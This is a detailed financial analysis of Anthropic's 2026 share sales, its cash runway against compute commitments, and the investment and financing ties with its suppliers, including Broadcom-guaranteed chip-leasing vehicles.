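Anthropic gets nothing from the shares that existing holders sold, so it raised about $117.6 billion, not $119.5 billion. Bank fees and other expenses will reduce that slightly.

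Some reports give a lower total of $107.3 billion, which was correct when they were published. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*, adds $81.3 billion from the public sale to $26 billion from the private placement. The banks running the sale later used their full option to buy another 147 million shares from Anthropic at the same price, which added $12.2 billion.

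Anthropic had marketed the shares at $70 to $78, and institutions reportedly placed orders worth about $400 billion. The final price was about 41% above the price in May and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic sold a little under 8% of itself and raised more than in all its earlier rounds since the start of 2025 combined. Its shares traded above $110 on 1 December, so it could probably raise more if needed, at least while investors stay this enthusiastic.

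Anthropic does not have to repay the money it raises by selling shares or pay interest on it, so that money is not credit. Signal #75's claim that the build-out is running on credit is therefore wrong about this money, and about revenue too. The convertible notes began as loans, but holders who convert them will receive shares instead of repayment.

### Whether the money covers the next twelve months

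At the end of September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, or $131.9 billion in total. It could also borrow up to $14.8 billion under existing credit arrangements, which Nolan's liquidity figure of $146.6 billion includes. Adding the proceeds of the flotation and private placement to the $131.9 billion gives about $249.5 billion before fees.

Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due by the end of September 2027. A year of revenue at the third-quarter pace would be $67.8 billion, enough to cover 96% of them.

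Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other costs. Its operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion. Subtracting $9.9 billion for compute and about $3.0 billion for donation matching, share-based pay and similar items leaves roughly $4.6 billion, or $18.5 billion a year. With those costs included, the shortfall grows to about $21 billion if revenue stays constant.

But revenue was still growing. Cape Fear Advisors projected two revenue paths for the four quarters to September 2027. The higher one continues the third quarter's growth of 47% a quarter. The lower one matches a growth rate that shrinks by about two-thirds every quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters of 2026. Growth would then almost stop by summer 2027.

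| Revenue path to September 2027 | Revenue | After $70.7 billion of commitments | After other costs of $18.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | $67.8 billion | –$2.9 billion | –$21.4 billion |
| Growth fades quickly | $81.7 billion | $11.0 billion | –$7.5 billion |
| Growth stays at 47% a quarter | $193.6 billion | $122.9 billion | $104.4 billion |

The last row is too optimistic, because a company that had grown that much would have hired more people and probably rented more compute. To break even, Anthropic needs about $89 billion in revenue over the year, which requires growth of about 11% a quarter, less than one-fourth of its latest growth rate.

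In the worst of these three cases, Anthropic would use less than a tenth of its cash. The gap could be about $17 billion larger if Anthropic keeps its SpaceX chips all year, because the $70.7 billion may include only about six months of rent for them. Anthropic could pay the extra amount too. Unless its revenue collapses, it has little risk of missing its payments before the autumn of 2027.

Anthropic's position is much tighter by the end of 2030. If revenue stays at $67.8 billion a year and other costs at $18.5 billion, revenue after those costs would total about $210 billion over the 51 months from October 2026. Together with the $249.5 billion of cash, that would give Anthropic $459 billion to meet the $451.6 billion it expects to fall due in that time. It would have only about $7 billion left, with another $449 billion of commitments still to meet.

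This rough calculation ignores the interest Anthropic would earn on its cash, which could be worth several billion dollars a year, and any conditional contracts that fall through. It also ignores tax, debt repayments, further price cuts and chips that Anthropic has yet to order. By this estimate, if revenue doesn't fall, the share sales give Anthropic about four years to raise it enough to cover its contracts.

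### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's revenue could fall while it still owes Google and Amazon minimum payments into the 2030s, a mismatch Kahn described in Fortune on the day the registration statement came out. About $13.1 billion of first-half revenue, or 80%, came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. Many of them can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice.

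Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments. It also expects its growth rate to decline over time.

In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, meaning contracted sales that it had not yet delivered. That is about 15% of the commitments due in the year from October, and just over 1% of the $900.9 billion. Anthropic has been trying to raise the figure by offering businesses lower prices if they sign non-cancelable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

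Anthropic may also lose some revenue for reasons other than demand. Cape Fear Advisors note Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that violated its usage policy. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, much of which Anthropic would presumably lose if it enforced the policy fully.

So far, demand has exceeded the computing Anthropic had available, and it paid $5.0 billion for short-term capacity in the third quarter because it had ordered too little in advance. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier, including those who left or cut back, now spend around nine times as much in total. By September, more than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over twelve months, according to Rijo.

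These figures are good evidence that Anthropic was right to buy more capacity in 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028 or 2029, when most of the payments are much larger. A retention rate of 900% mostly reflects how little those customers were spending a year ago, and customers who can multiply their usage within a year without signing anything can also reduce it quickly.

According to Williams, Anthropic will have no trouble paying if its revenue keeps growing exponentially. But it could struggle if demand for Claude Code and its other products is close to saturation, because it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend. The payment schedule supports that estimate. If compute still took 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, the roughly $117 billion a year due from late 2027 to 2030 would correspond to annual revenue of about $200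 billion, three times the current pace.

The third-quarter results don't show which is more likely. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, less than the $6.8 billion increase in the second quarter. A shortage of computing may have held sales back, in which case the slowdown is weak evidence about demand. The price cuts suggest that competition also contributed. Growth did stop for a while at OpenAI, where annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes.

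## Suppliers that invest in Anthropic and lend to it

Several of Anthropic's computing suppliers have also funded it. Amazon and Google are by far the largest of these investors. By Cape Fear Advisors' count, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the flotation and Google owned 13.4%. Both have promised more money if Anthropic meets certain conditions.

The suppliers' shares in Anthropic, called Class N, carry no votes. Anthropic describes the holders of these shares as "primarily strategic business partners". The prospectus identifies principal holders and related parties by their voting shares. As Cape Fear Advisors point out, Anthropic's largest business relationships therefore fall outside the sections that normally disclose such dealings.

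### Amazon

Amazon bought $8.0 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to an Amazon quarterly report cited by Cape Fear Advisors. In April 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, depending on "certain commercial milestones". Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. In return, it gets up to 5 GW of capacity, mostly on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

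The filings broadly match the announcement. Anthropic's minimum commitment is $110.0 billion, and Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of preferred shares. The "up to $20 billion" seems to combine two arrangements. Zinner describes a facility of up to $15 billion, which Anthropic can call on in $5 billion steps as it meets milestones for computing capacity. Amazon's quarterly report also lists Amazon's option to invest up to $5.0 billion in Anthropic's future share sales.

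The $15 billion facility is the closest of Amazon's arrangements to plain vendor financing, because the money becomes available as the capacity arrives and the bills for it start. It expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, or around May 2029. Amazon now receives shares for whatever Anthropic draws until its stake reaches a 12% cap, and interest-free notes for the rest. Amazon already has more notes than it can convert under the cap, so a draw today would probably be an interest-free loan.

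The cap is also why some of Amazon's older notes haven't converted into shares. Before the flotation, Amazon held notes with $6.2 billion of principal, convertible into about 1.84 billion shares. About 293 million of those were issued at the flotation. The remaining notes, with about $5.2 billion of principal if principal falls in proportion to the shares issued, convert at the end of each quarter as the cap allows. Amazon's 14.6% stake is above 12%, presumably because the cap uses a wider count of shares. If any notes reach maturity, Amazon can take cash or deduct the debt from money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

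That $5.2 billion is supplier credit in the ordinary sense, and Amazon holds all of Anthropic's outstanding convertible notes. But Anthropic has enough cash to repay the notes many times over, and Amazon is very unlikely to want repayment, because the shares it would get by converting them are worth about 25 times the principal.

Amazon has invested a total of $13.0 billion in Anthropic. At $83 a share, its Anthropic shares and remaining notes are worth about $289 billion, more than two and a half times what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon by 2036.

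### Google

Google had invested more than $3 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to The Decoder. In April 2026, days after Amazon's announcement, Google agreed to invest another $10 billion in cash, and $30 billion more if Anthropic hit performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) linked the investment to an expanded deal for computing from Google and Broadcom.

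Google's 2026 agreement with Anthropic probably allows it to invest less than the $40 billion reported in headlines. Google bought about $10.0 billion of preferred shares, agreed to a facility of up to $20 billion that Anthropic can request until December 2030, and received an option to buy shares alongside the flotation. Zinner reports that using the option reduces the facility by up to $10 billion. Google used the option in full in November, paying $10.0 billion. If the full reduction applied, $10 billion of the facility remains, and Google can invest at most $30 billion under the agreement. The headline figure appears to count the facility and the option without the reduction.

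In return, Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, excluding the additional TPUs (Google's AI chips) it will buy from Google and other suppliers. An older report put its purchases from Google at $200 billion, but that figure is still unexplained, so $121.3 billion is the safer one to compare with the investment.

Google's remaining funding depends on conditions in certain computing agreements and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets. But *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that the public copies of the contracts omit these targets and the capacity milestones for Amazon's facility. So an outside investor can't tell how far revenue could fall before the funding was at risk.

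Google's facility gives Anthropic little protection against weak sales, since Google can defer the part tied to revenue. Anthropic can get the money most easily when sales are strong and it needs the money least. If sales fell far enough, Anthropic could lose access to the funding and still owe Google the minimum payments.

Amazon and Google bought their preferred shares at a favorable valuation of $350 billion, not counting the money Anthropic had raised in February. (The Decoder gives Google's price as $380 billion, which includes that money.) By April, other investors had offered to invest at a valuation of more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). At that valuation, the $15 billion from Amazon and Google would have bought less than half as many shares.

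One explanation is that Anthropic accepted a low price for its shares to secure scarce computing. If so, it has paid for part of that computing in cheap shares, a cost that doesn't appear in its compute bill. But Google signed its agreement in March, so the price it agreed to may have been out of date by the time the deal was announced.

### Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD

On 18 November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that the $30 billion funding round in February 2026 included "a portion" of the Microsoft and Nvidia money.

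Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft has since grown by more than half. It was at least $44.9 billion in the October filing and at least $47.2 billion in the final prospectus. Microsoft's investment is much smaller, at most $6 billion even if the $1 billion it paid in November was on top of its full earlier pledge.

There is no similar purchase total for Nvidia. Anthropic gets much of its Nvidia capacity from companies such as SpaceX and Lambda, which buy the chips and rent them out. Nvidia also supports some of the neoclouds that serve Anthropic, so its $10 billion investment in Anthropic is only part of the help it gives.

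AMD, Nvidia's main rival in these chips, promised in July 2026 to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic plans to use up to 2 GW of AMD's MI450 chips, and AMD expects to start deploying the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026).

AMD paid $2.5 billion for Anthropic shares in November, although Anthropic's commitment to buy AMD's chips still depends on terms that include pricing and financing. Because AMD invested before Anthropic had a firm obligation to buy, the investment looks more like an incentive to choose AMD's chips than a way to pay for an order.

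### The $26 billion private placement

Each of the seven buyers in the November placement had promised a sum in dollars, and the flotation price of $83 determined how many shares it got.

| Buyer | Amount | Shares | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | Cloud computing and TPUs |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | AI chips, largely through cloud companies |
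| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30.1 million | AI chips, planned from 2027 |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Leased chips |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Memory used in AI chips |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Cloud computing |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6.0 million | Chip manufacturing, through its parent TSMC |
| **Total** | **$26.0 billion** | **313.3 million** | |

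Micron and TSMC are further up the supply chain than the others. Anthropic mentions Micron as one of only three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC as the manufacturer that makes it dependent on Taiwan.

Anthropic paid its banks no fee on the placement shares, which saved it about $176 million. The buyers didn't have to promise to keep the shares for a set time, although securities law restricts how soon they can resell them.

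Much of the $26 billion was not a new commitment. Google used an existing option to make its purchase, and AMD's purchase counted toward its July pledge. Cape Fear Advisors suggest that Nvidia's $10 billion fulfilled its 2025 agreement, but stress that this is their own inference. If Nvidia had already invested some of its pledge in February, part of its November purchase must be new. Adding the whole placement to the earlier pledges would therefore count up to $22.5 billion twice, or slightly more if Microsoft's purchase was also part of its 2025 pledge.

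Amazon, which wasn't one of the seven buyers, holds notes that convert into a fixed number of shares. A higher flotation price therefore made its notes more valuable, but meant the seven buyers got fewer shares for their money.

| Share price | Shares bought for $26.0 billion | Value of Amazon's 1.84 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| $74, the middle of the marketed range | 351.4 million | $136.2 billion |
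| $83, the final price | 313.3 million | $152.8 billion |

Amazon pays about $3.37 a share under the notes because it agreed to the terms when Anthropic was much smaller. It took a bigger risk than the November buyers and has made far more. Anthropic received $6.2 billion for shares that would have brought in $152.8 billion at the flotation price.

### The charge of circular financing

Critics of these deals argue that the money flows back to the suppliers that provided it. When Amazon announced its investment in April, Ars Technica ran the headline *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon, will use it to buy Amazon chips* (2026).

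Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on computing from the same cloud company. That computing costs $3 billion to supply. The cloud company reports $5 billion of sales and $2 billion of profit, because the investment counts as an asset, not an expense. It has $3 billion less cash than before and owns shares that cost $5 billion.

The cloud company has in effect accepted shares as payment. If the shares are worth $5 billion, the profit is real, but if they turn out to be worthless, it has lost $3 billion on a sale that looked profitable. In the meantime, investors who see only the rising sales may pay too much for the cloud company's own shares.

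Circular financing can also support an AI developer's valuation. New money and computing contracts make the developer look stronger, other investors pay a higher price, and the supplier records a higher value for the shares it already owns. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from revaluing its holdings after the February round. That paper gain was almost as large as the $17.8 billion operating profit that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, earned in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

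These gains depend on the valuation method. At the end of September, Amazon valued its notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Both companies can now use a stock market price, but the gains still aren't cash.

### Do the investments pay for the purchases?

The investments by the three big cloud companies are much smaller than the purchases Anthropic has promised them.

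| Supplier | Most it has invested so far | Further money available | Anthropic's minimum purchases | Investment, including further money, as a share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $13 billion | Up to $20 billion, including its option | $110.0 billion | 30% |
| Google | About $23 billion | About $10 billion | $121.3 billion | 27% |
| Microsoft | $6 billion | None known | $47.2 billion | 13% |

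Even if these suppliers invest everything in the table, they will cover about a quarter of the minimum purchases, and Anthropic must get the rest from other sources.

This comparison favors the suppliers because it sets money that arrives early against purchases spread over seven to ten years. Sean puts the average minimum purchase at about $16.5 billion a year from Google and $11.0 billion from Amazon. At those rates, the $20 billion Google has invested in 2026 would pay for more than a year of computing, and Amazon's latest $5 billion would pay for about five months.

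A better comparison is with Anthropic's actual compute spending, which was about $18.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The $15 billion that Amazon and Google invested that spring could have paid for nearly four-fifths of it, so the accusation isn't absurd.

But Anthropic didn't need the $15 billion to pay that bill. It had $33.3 billion of revenue over the same nine months, and by Mowshowitz's count it still held nearly all the capital it had raised, so little of that capital can have come back to Amazon or Google as sales. PitchBook (2026) had described $126.8 billion of the capital as "deployed", but it was writing before the filing became public.

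The charge fits the earlier years better. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute bill was about twice its revenue. Investors had to cover the difference, and Amazon was among both its main investors and its main suppliers. But Anthropic was also raising billions from investors who sold it no computing, and no one can trace a particular investor's money to a particular bill.

Suppliers have also provided a minority of Anthropic's capital. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO amid rapid growth* (2026), outside backers and suppliers together invested more than $90 billion in the first five months of 2026. Amazon and Google invested $15 billion of that, at most about a sixth.

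The claim that suppliers inflated Anthropic's valuation is also weak for 2026. Amazon and Google invested at less than half the price other investors were offering in April, so their investments are unlikely to have pushed the valuation up. In November, suppliers paid the price set in Anthropic's initial public offering, in which the public bought $93.5 billion of shares, including some sold by existing holders. Those investors may have been too optimistic, but most of them were not trying to sell computing to Anthropic.

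### How much the suppliers depend on the sales

Anthropic's contracts make up a small part of the largest suppliers' revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the average yearly commitment equals 4.1% of total revenue at Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1% at Microsoft and 1.5% at Amazon. The figure is about 39% at Broadcom and 63% at SpaceX.

Amazon's total revenue understates Anthropic's effect on the company, since most of that revenue comes from shopping. Anthropic's minimum commitment averages $11.0 billion a year, about 6% of AWS's annual sales at the third-quarter pace. Investors also care about growth. AWS's quarterly sales rose by about $13 billion over the year, and a quarter of Anthropic's average yearly minimum would be about a fifth of that increase if all of it were new revenue. Actual payments could be higher or lower. Anthropic also accounts for about 19% of AWS's backlog, the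 contracted sales that AWS has yet to deliver.

Anthropic therefore matters to AWS's growth, but AWS would still be growing quickly without it. Amazon can't simply get its investment back as profit, because it has to buy chips, buildings and power to deliver what it sells. Amazon's free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion in the year to September, mainly because of its spending on AI infrastructure. If Anthropic failed, unused capacity could hurt Amazon more than losing the $13 billion it invested.

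### When vendor financing is ordinary

Defenders of these deals reply that sellers often help customers to buy. Car makers lend to drivers, and no one regards those sales as fake. This works because the drivers want the cars and can repay the loans from their wages. It went wrong around 2000, when makers of telecoms equipment lent heavily to new phone companies, many of which never found enough paying customers. The equipment makers had recorded the sales long before the loans went bad.

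By this standard, the important question is whether Anthropic's own customers want what it sells and can pay for it. Its revenue so far suggests both are true, but some of that revenue reaches Anthropic through its investors. About 44% of its sales in the first nine months of 2026 went through cloud companies' marketplaces, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026).

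Most marketplace sales probably go to outside customers, since businesses use the marketplaces to buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Claude themselves. *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing the three as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". The 44% figure doesn't separate their own purchases from sales to others.

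Even if all marketplace sales were circular and were excluded, Anthropic would still have had about $18.6 billion of revenue over the nine months, almost enough to cover its compute bill before staff costs. The true share of revenue from investors is probably far below 44%. At OpenAI, about 9% of 2025 revenue came from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, according to reported accounts cited by Cape Fear Advisors. A comparable figure for Anthropic would settle much of the argument.

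It would also help to know where Anthropic's customers get their money. A bank that pays for Claude out of its profits is better evidence of lasting demand than a start-up that pays with its investors' money.

The clearest sign of healthy vendor financing in future accounts would be that Anthropic keeps paying for its computing out of customer revenue as the bills grow. It would be worrying if suppliers invested more, or relaxed their conditions, just as large payments to them fell due. Drawing on Amazon's or Google's facility wouldn't mean much on its own, because even a rich company has reason to accept an interest-free loan. Anthropic had drawn nothing from Google's facility by the end of June.

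The suppliers' existing promises are too small to fund Anthropic's purchases from them for long. Amazon's facility, the rest of Google's and the unused half of AMD's pledge come to about $27.5 billion, which would cover less than three months of the roughly $117 billion a year that Anthropic expects to owe from late 2027 to 2030. Broadcom's promise to finance chip rent is larger than those three combined.

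## Chips bought by financing vehicles and leased to Anthropic

Broadcom, the US chip designer that develops TPUs with Google, guarantees much of the debt of two special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), which plan to borrow about $98 billion to buy chips for Anthropic. The SPVs will own the chips and owe the debt, and Anthropic will pay rent. Broadcom has also agreed to take up to $42 billion of chip rent in notes instead of cash. It bought $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026, a small part of its financial support.

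### How the money moves

The arrangement starts with a contract to buy the chips and another to lease them to Anthropic. The chips come in racks, cabinets that also hold the networking equipment connecting them. In June 2026 Broadcom transferred some of these contracts to an investor, according to its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Broadcom therefore had a customer for the racks before it brought in the investor to pay for them.

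The SPV borrows to buy the racks, but it doesn't need all the money at once. Investors committed the capital in advance and the SPV draws it over several years, according to *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026) by Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised the investment firm Apollo on the June deal. The SPV therefore doesn't have to find new lenders halfway through the deliveries, when they might be less willing to fund AI.

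Once the racks are running in a data center, Anthropic pays rent to the SPV, which uses it to pay interest and repay the debt. The leases in the June deal last five years. If any debt remains after that, the SPV has to repay it by selling the chips or renting them out again.

The SPV owns the chips throughout, so Anthropic's creditors couldn't seize them if Anthropic went bankrupt. The SPV's lenders normally have a first lien on the chips, which is a legal right to take them ahead of other creditors if the SPV doesn't repay its debt. In that case, the lenders could also collect the rent that Anthropic owed, but they couldn't make Anthropic repay the loan.

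This protects Anthropic less than it might seem, because the rent has to cover most of what the SPV borrows, plus interest, and few lenders would finance the chips if Anthropic could hand them back early. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the June deal closed, says the structure was reportedly intended to be off-balance-sheet. The SPV's notes can stay off Anthropic's balance sheet, but Anthropic's obligation to pay rent goes on it once the lease begins.

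### The $35 billion deal in June

Broadcom (2026) announced the first vehicle on 9 June with Apollo and Blackstone, which invest and lend for clients such as pension funds and insurers. The vehicle's $35 billion is for more than 1 GW of computing capacity for Anthropic. The deal is the first on a platform designed to support more than 20 GW of Broadcom's custom chips through 2028, for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI.

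The chips were due to start going into sites run by the neocloud Fluidstack in mid-2026, according to Quartz (2026). The SPV pays only for the chips and related equipment, so lenders financing the buildings are taking a separate risk.

Quartz also gives Bloomberg's breakdown of the debt:

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Backed by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Yes |
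| A2 notes | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The layers total $34.5 billion, which reports round to $35 billion. Augment had earlier put the A2 notes at about $25 billion and the whole deal at roughly $36 billion. The lower total is probably more accurate because it dates from after the deal closed.

The B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes because they rank behind both layers of senior debt, A1 and A2, and Broadcom does not guarantee them. If Treasuries yielded 4%, the A1 notes would pay 5% and the whole deal would cost about 6%.

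That is a very low rate for an AI developer that had only just made its first operating profit. Around the same time, IREN paid 5.96% on notes backed by its contract with Microsoft. Broadcom's guarantee allowed Anthropic's lessor to borrow at a similar rate to IREN, though the notes may differ in other ways.

About half of the debt went to investors beyond the original lenders, according to people familiar with the deal cited by Communications Today.

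### Does Broadcom guarantee $29 billion or all the senior debt?

Press reports generally describe Broadcom as backing all $30 billion of the senior notes, while Cape Fear Advisors counts $29 billion of guaranteed debt. Broadcom's quarterly report supports $29 billion as a maximum, but the guarantee is not a simple promise to repay that amount of notes.

Broadcom guarantees the customer's lease payments over five-year terms. Its exposure grows as the racks go into service and falls as the customer pays rent, with a maximum of $29 billion. Broadcom doesn't name the customer or the investor, but the deal's date, size and type match those of the Anthropic vehicle.

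The rising and falling exposure probably explains the $1 billion difference. Anthropic will have paid some rent on the first racks by the time the last ones arrive, so the guaranteed amount may never reach the full $30 billion. Broadcom still in effect supports all the senior debt, because the SPV needs the guaranteed payments to repay it.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can reduce its exposure by taking over the lease or selling the racks. The $29 billion is therefore the most Broadcom could owe, and its actual loss could be much smaller.

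Augment describes Broadcom's promise as residual-value support, but the quarterly report describes it as a rent backstop. If Anthropic pays all its rent and the chips are worthless when the lease ends, Broadcom would owe nothing under a rent backstop but could owe billions under a residual-value guarantee.

### The $63 billion vehicle in October

The second deal is almost twice as large. Broadcom announced it in *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) on 26 October, the day Anthropic's registration statement became public. A new SPV will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries are expected to start in 2027.

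Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien loans, which have first claim on the assets. Blackstone is the only provider of the committed part of the second-lien loans, which rank below the first-lien loans. The announcement doesn't name the SPV's owner or give the size of each layer.

*Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report published by KSL, cites two sources who put the first-lien debt at about $43.5 billion. If the $63 billion includes no equity, the second lien would be about $19.5 billion.

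| | June vehicle | October vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Total financing | About $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Senior or first-lien debt | $30.0 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Junior or second-lien debt | $4.5 billion | About $19.5 billion |
| Broadcom's support | Lease payments, up to $29 billion | Residual value, up to the amount of the first-lien debt |
| First deliveries | Mid-2026 | 2027 |

Broadcom calls its support for the October vehicle "residual value support" and sets it equal to the first-lien debt, or 69% of the financing. The chips are unlikely to keep that much of their value through a lease of several years, so the guarantee probably also applies if the lease ends early. The SPV would then sell the chips, and Broadcom would cover any shortfall on the first-lien debt. Reuters similarly describes the support as effectively a significant guarantee.

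Broadcom's support also leaves a much larger share of the October financing uncovered. The junior layer made up 13% of the June deal and about 31% of the October one. Lenders may have become more willing to rely on Anthropic after its rapid growth in 2026, or Broadcom may have wanted to limit its exposure. Without the second lien's interest rate, it is hard to tell which mattered more.

### What the rent might be

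The exact rents aren't public, but a simple example gives a sense of their size. Suppose an SPV borrows $35 billion on the first day, buys the chips, and receives five equal rent payments, one at the end of each year. Assume the lease has to earn 7% a year, about a percentage point more than the estimated cost of the June debt, to leave room for the SPV's expenses and profit.

The rent also depends on the chips' residual value. The table compares chips that end up worthless with chips that keep 20% of their original price. Both residual values are assumptions, as is the 7% rate.

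| Value of the chips after five years | Annual rent | Total rent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About $8.5 billion | About $42.7 billion |
| 20%, or $7 billion | About $7.3 billion | About $36.6 billion |

If the chips keep 20% of their value, Anthropic can pay $1.2 billion less each year, because the sale of the used chips covers the last $7 billion of debt. A cautious lender may refuse to count on that sale unless a guarantor promises to cover any shortfall, which is called a residual-value guarantee. If the chips sell for only $3 billion, for example, the guarantor pays the other $4 billion.

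The guarantee is therefore worth up to $1.2 billion a year to Anthropic, which has a present value of about $5 billion at the same 7% rate. The guarantor pays nothing if the chips sell for at least $7 billion, and at most $7 billion if they are worthless.

A guarantee that also covers early default can be worth more, because chips may lose value faster than the SPV repays its debt. If the chips lost about 28% of their value every year, they would retain 20% after five years. Two years into the cheaper lease, they would be worth $18.4 billion, but the SPV would still owe $24.9 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying then, the shortfall would be $6.5 billion. It would be about $16 billion if the chips had lost half their value every year.

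If the example's terms applied to both vehicles and the chips had no residual value, rent on the $98 billion of chips would be roughly $24 billion a year once they had all arrived. That is a fifth of what Anthropic expects to owe each year from late 2027 to 2030. Over five years the rent would come to about $120 billion, or 13% of the $900.9 billion total.

This part of the build-out is financed with debt, as Signal #75 claimed, but the borrowers are Anthropic's suppliers. Adding the $98 billion of debt to the rent would count the same money twice, because the rent repays the debt.

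### Depreciation and outdated chips

When a company buys chips, it normally spreads their cost over their useful life as depreciation. If it leases them instead, this expense may still appear in its own accounts rather than the owner's. Under US accounting rules, a lease counts as a finance lease if it lasts for most of the chips' useful life or if the rent covers nearly all of their value. The company leasing the chips then accounts for them much as if it had bought them with a loan.

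The example lease would probably meet that test. If the chips last six years, a five-year lease covers 83% of their life, and companies commonly treat 75% or more as most of an asset's life. Anthropic would then write off the leased chips over the five years and record interest on the rent it still owed.

If the chips had no residual value, the write-off would be $7.0 billion a year. Interest would add about $2.5 billion in the first year and $0.6 billion in the fifth. The total expense would fall from about $9.5 billion to $7.6 billion, even though Anthropic would pay the same $8.5 billion in rent every year.

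This could make Anthropic's future operating results look better, because companies usually report interest below operating profit. The part of the rent treated as interest would no longer count as an operating cost. A fall in compute costs as a share of revenue could then partly reflect the accounting rather than cheaper computing.

The accounting also doesn't protect Anthropic from better chips coming out. If a new TPU makes the old ones uncompetitive in year three, Anthropic still owes rent for years four and five. A residual-value guarantee protects the lenders from a low resale price but doesn't give Anthropic newer chips.

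### Rent that Anthropic can pay in notes

Broadcom's other form of support would create debt that Anthropic itself owes. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes to cover quarterly payments on an equipment lease. Rijo explains that Anthropic can use the notes only for rent and that Broadcom never hands over cash. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* calls this lending, which is accurate because Broadcom supplies the chips and is paid later.

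The notes carry high interest, at 9% a year in normal conditions and 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with a note and repaid it after an illustrative five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% or about $1.90 billion at 13%.

Anthropic has about $250 billion in cash and short-term investments after its share sales, so it has little reason to borrow at 9% to pay its rent. The notes would be much more useful if its revenue fell and other lenders pulled back, but Broadcom would then be lending to a weaker customer.

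The $42 billion may overlap with the June SPV. Broadcom passed some of its lease contracts to the SPV about ten weeks after the note agreement took effect, so the notes may originally have covered some of the same chips. Adding the $42 billion to Broadcom's guarantees could therefore overstate its total exposure.

### The TPUs due from 2028 to 2031

Anthropic must buy extra TPUs from 2028 to 2031, but the cost is uncertain. Its estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion isn't in its table of contractual commitments because the table covers only amounts that are fixed or have a minimum.

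Based roughly on the June deal, suppliers would need to buy about $103 billion to $123 billion of chips if the estimate covered only chip rent, on the same terms as the example with no residual value. That would be somewhat more than the two existing vehicles combined, and enough for at least 3 GW at the June price. If the estimate also includes buildings, power or Google's cloud services, it would cover fewer chips.

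Suppliers might use more SPVs to finance these chips, or Google might pay for many of them itself. The $63 billion and the $125 billion to $150 billion may overlap, because part of the October deal could fall within the estimate if its deliveries continue into 2028.

### The case for using Broadcom's credit

The main advantage is cheaper borrowing. In the lease example, with no residual value, annual rent would be about $8.3 billion at a 6% rate. At the 8.5% that investors wanted on the unguaranteed June notes, it would be about $8.9 billion, or nearly $3 billion more over five years. This only roughly measures the guarantee's value, because lenders with first claim on the chips would probably accept less than 8.5%, but might not lend as much as $35 billion without Broadcom.

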